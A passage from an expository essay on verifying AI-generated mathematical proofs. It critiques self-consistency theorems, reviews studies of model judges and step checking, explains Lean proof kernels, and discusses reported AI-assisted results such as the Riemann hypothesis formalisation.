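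samples, rounded up. For $\tau = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is $2 \times 4.605 / 0.16 = 57.6$, or 58 samples. Liu and Fang get 11.5 and recommend 12, which is what the formula gives without the factor of 2 and the square. The bound is cautious, and an exact calculation shows that 31 samples would do. With 12, however, the correct samples fail to form a majority about 12 percent of the time.

Even 58 samples would not help much with proofs. If 70 percent of a model's proofs are valid, the theorem doesn't identify which ones are valid, and someone who picks a proof at random still has a 30 percent chance of getting an invalid one.

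The convergence theorem is false. Let $f(s)$ be the probability that a response contains the statement $s$ and that $s$ is correct there, and let $\hat{f}(s)$ be the share of samples that contain $s$. Liu and Fang state that if the probability of generating an incorrect statement is below one half, then

$$\mathbb{P}\left(|f(s) - \hat{f}(s)| > \delta\right) \le 2e^{-2k\delta^2}$$

Suppose 40 percent of samples contain a certain false statement. Its true score $f(s)$ is 0, but the estimate $\hat{f}(s)$ converges to 0.4. With 100 samples and $\delta = 0.3$, the chance of a gap larger than 0.3 is at most 3 in 100 million according to the theorem, but the actual chance is over 97 percent. The share of samples containing a statement converges to the probability that the model writes it, whether or not it is true.

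Another theorem concerns entropy. Let $Y$ be the response, $X$ the question and $C$ a "self-consistency constraint". Liu and Fang prove that

$$H(Y \mid X, C) \le H(Y \mid X) - I(Y; C \mid X)$$

The two sides are equal by the definition of mutual information, so the result holds for any variable $C$, even one that records whether the response has an odd number of letters. Nothing in the theorem distinguishes correct responses from wrong ones, so it doesn't support Liu and Fang's conclusion that consistency concentrates probability around correct responses.

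They also claim an exponential benefit from checking intermediate steps. In a chain of $T$ steps that fails if any step fails, they say that lowering the error rate per step from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon'$ divides the chance of a final error by at least $\left((1-\epsilon')/(1-\epsilon)\right)^T$. For thirty steps and a reduction from 0.10 to 0.05, this factor is 5.1, but the chance of a final error falls only from 0.96 to 0.79, a factor of 1.2. The formula actually gives the increase in the chance that *every* step is right, which rises from 0.04 to 0.21.

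None of these theorems connects the structure of a set of proofs to their correctness. Liu and Fang do state a proposition that, under "mild conditions", the expected correctness of the reasoning rises with $\Psi$, but they neither name the conditions nor prove the proposition. Some condition is necessary, because a model could repeat one faulty proof on hard theorems and write varied valid proofs on easy ones. $\Psi$ would then be higher for the theorems where the reasoning was wrong.

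### The reported gains

The experiments used GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini Ultra and Mixtral 8x22B. Single samples were valid proofs 62.4 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for majority voting over ten samples, 74.9 percent for a method that called external tools, and 79.1 percent for structured self-consistency.

Liu and Fang report an improvement of 8.3 percent over a single sample, but the difference in their table is 16.7 percentage points, or 27 percent in relative terms. No other row of the table gives 8.3 either. They also report a gain of 9.6 percent for algebra, where the table shows a difference of 15.5 points.

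It would be hard to attribute either gain to agreement, because the method also includes the soundness check and a step that repairs suspect statements, and no experiment measures proof validity without them. The description of the set-up also omits the names of the theorems and any explanation of how majority voting works when proofs almost never match.

Better support comes from twelve mathematics professionals' ratings of 240 outputs. The method's score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with their correctness ratings. But the same comparison includes a correlation of 0.62 for single samples, which have no agreement to measure, so it is unclear what the figures compare.

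### Voting on verdicts

One can ask a model repeatedly whether a single proof is correct, instead of comparing different proofs. Each verdict is one word, so the verdicts can be compared directly. The voting theorems then apply again, provided that the right verdict on that proof is the model's most probable one.

In April 2026, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested six models as judges in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*: two that were frontier models at the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models. The models judged model-written olympiad solutions that human experts had graded. In most cases, only solutions with full marks counted as correct.

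Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so guessing would score 50 percent. It ranged from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Naik and colleagues also asked for each verdict three times and measured consistency as how often all three matched. The smaller models were at most about 10 points less accurate than the frontier models but up to 25 points less consistent, so judging the models by consistency would exaggerate the difference in their accuracy.

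Changing the prompt could matter more than changing the model. A prompt requiring strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points and led the models in general to reject correct proofs. Repeating the same prompt can't remove this bias, because the prompt causes it.

The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models. The two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B repeated the proof's invalid step in its own check and approved the proof. In another, it made up a missing part of the argument and then accepted the proof as complete.

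To counter these failures, Naik and colleagues had an AI coding agent search for prompts that would lead GPT-OSS-120B to the actual errors in 140 flawed proofs. Twelve prompts together exposed all but three of the errors, while the best single prompt exposed 108. One of the twelve tells the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs repairing, which uses the model's tendency to fill gaps to find them. The prompts also rejected up to 37.3 percent of correct proofs, so it would be too harsh to reject a proof whenever a single prompt does.

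Their final method therefore takes a vote among twelve verdicts, five from repeated runs of a general grading prompt and one from each of seven specialised prompts. A proof passes if at least eight verdicts are favourable. A proof with no favourable verdicts from the general prompt therefore always fails, and one with five still needs three from the specialised prompts. On one dataset, voting raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 percent and its rate of matching verdicts from 76.8 to 92.0 percent.

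The rise in accuracy is the more important result, because voting makes verdicts more consistent almost automatically. If each call accepts a given proof with probability 0.8, three single verdicts all match 52 percent of the time. If each verdict instead combines twelve calls and accepts the proof when at least eight of them do, three verdicts all match 80 percent of the time. These figures are the same whether or not the proof is valid.

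A vote with high balanced accuracy can still accept mostly invalid proofs when valid proofs are rare. Suppose 10 percent of a model's attempts at a hard theorem are valid, and the vote accepts 88 percent of valid proofs and 12 percent of invalid ones. An accepted proof is then valid with probability $0.088/(0.088 + 0.108)$, or about 45 percent.

### Checking steps or counting answers

Checking a proof step by step takes computation that could otherwise generate more samples. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues compared the two uses in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (November 2026), with a system that some of them had built earlier. In this system, one model rewrites an answer as a chain of steps, each backed by a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem. Other models judge the steps, and the system either certifies the answer or declines.

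The main configuration, run three times on 100 GPQA questions, certified 35 percent of attempts. Of the certified answers, 87.6 percent matched the answer key, compared with 56.3 percent of the solver's first answers. The process used about as many output tokens as eight samples from the solver. A vote over eight samples, restricted to questions with high agreement, also answered 35 percent of the questions, and 82.9 percent of those answers were right.

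The difference of 4.8 points has a 95 percent interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't establish which method selects answers better. A vote over 30 samples did better than either method, getting 92.7 percent right on 41 percent of the questions, but it used 1.57 times as many tokens in total as the step checker.

Step checking also produces a chain of reasoning that a reader can inspect, which a vote doesn't. Gupta and colleagues gave the 105 certified chains to outside models without the answer key. These auditors accepted 61.0 to 67.6 percent of the chains, depending on the rule for combining their verdicts. In 25 cases the answer matched the key, but the auditor that read all the chains rejected the reasoning. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, because the auditors saw a shortened version of each chain, and no human or proof checker determined which verdicts were correct.

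The auditors' agreement with each other needs care too. Gupta and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two auditors each accept 90 percent of chains at random, they agree 82 percent of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), and $\kappa$ is zero. The open models were close to this case. They accepted about 89 to 94 percent of the chains, and $\kappa$ was 0.04 for one pair and slightly below zero for another. Two proprietary models reached a $\kappa$ of 0.57 on the 57 chains both judged, which is well above chance but doesn't rule out shared errors.

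The system's failure to certify an answer was also poor evidence that the answer was wrong. In a separate diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems failed while the system was still building the chain, before any judge had seen a step.

### What a proof checker checks

Lean checks proofs mechanically instead of relying on opinions about them. The theorem and its proof are written in Lean's formal language, and software expands the proof into a fully detailed proof term. A small program called the kernel checks every inference in the term against fixed logical rules. In slides about Lean, Leonardo de Moura, who started the project in 2013, says that users need to trust only this kernel. One slide shows an attempt to prove that reversing the list 1, 2, 3 gives 1, 2, 3. The automation reduces the claim to "false" and gets no further, so Lean rejects the proof.

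*Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". The result of the check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on how often that author has been wrong. A sound kernel accepts no invalid proofs, so the likelihood ratio of one acceptance in the witness formula is infinite. Running the same kernel again adds no evidence, because it returns the same result for the same proof.

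Repeated sampling is still useful with a proof checker, but as a search instead of a vote. If each attempt yields a valid formal proof with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent. The checker identifies a valid proof no matter how many other attempts fail. A correct short answer that appeared in only 1 percent of samples would almost certainly lose a vote.

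OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October 2026 included work with and without this kind of check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. The three manuscripts contained the same mistake because two depended on the first, so their agreement did not independently confirm the results.

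Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable and was mainly concerned about those that Lean had not checked. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Lean's kernel would reject a formal proof if a sign error broke an inference, however many manuscripts repeated the error.

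### Agreement between checkers

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. Lean (2026) lists several kernels that check the same proofs, including the main one in C++ and others in Rust and in Lean itself, and anyone can submit another. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug or has run into a technical limit, and developers look for the cause instead of taking a vote.

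Agreement between proof-checking kernels is better evidence than agreement between samples because the kernels have less in common than the samples do. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of a kernel is unlikely to appear in another because programmers have written the versions in different languages.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, relied on such checks from the start. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct, in an announcement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups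 confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had run Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, explains what a kernel leaves unchecked. A file can add axioms of its own, which amounts to assuming something instead of proving it. It can contain the word "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, and everything built on that gap will still go through. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes extra assumptions. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean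 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A kernel also can't determine whether the formal theorem is the one people care about. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and means to write "for every $n$ there is a prime $p$ with $p > n$". By mistake they write $p + n > n$ instead. The prime 2 satisfies this for every $n$, so there is a valid one-line proof that every kernel will accept, but it doesn't show that there are infinitely many primes.

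Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what was intended, and agreement is useful again here. If two people translate a theorem into Lean separately and their versions are equivalent, a slip like the one above is less likely. Lean can check a proof that each version implies the other, which gives an exact test for a match that informal proofs lack. But that proof must not work by proving both statements outright, since any two proved theorems imply each other. Forty translations by one language model could also be equivalent because they all contain the same misreading.

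The Riemann hypothesis had an advantage here. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof. According to unwire.hk, the theorem that Alpöge proved is identical to the definition in Mathlib, and two independent comparison tools ruled out the substitution of an easier one. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that the communities that certified the proof checked that the formal statement of the problem was right, that the code compiled, that it proved the intended theorem, and that the proof was valid.

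Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). This is a good test of whether the formal statement expresses the hypothesis, because the known arguments should not have worked if the statement had accidentally been too weak.

A correct formal proof can also differ from the text published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct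 proofs. The Lean kernel's acceptance of the code therefore supports the theorem but not the paper's argument, which readers still have to check.

The dispute over OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is about the theorem itself. OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists, which is part of a Millennium Prize problem, and the physicists reviewing the work later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the code proves a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem accepts only if other techniques establish further properties of the theory. If the objection is right, the proof can be valid and still not solve that part of the prize problem. Checking the proof with more kernels could not resolve the disagreement, because it depends on what the official description requires.

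Some problems don't yet have a suitable formal statement to prove. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, listed in Lean's package index (Reservoir), gives formal statements of the prize problems but marks the one for the Hodge conjecture as incomplete and not a valid target.
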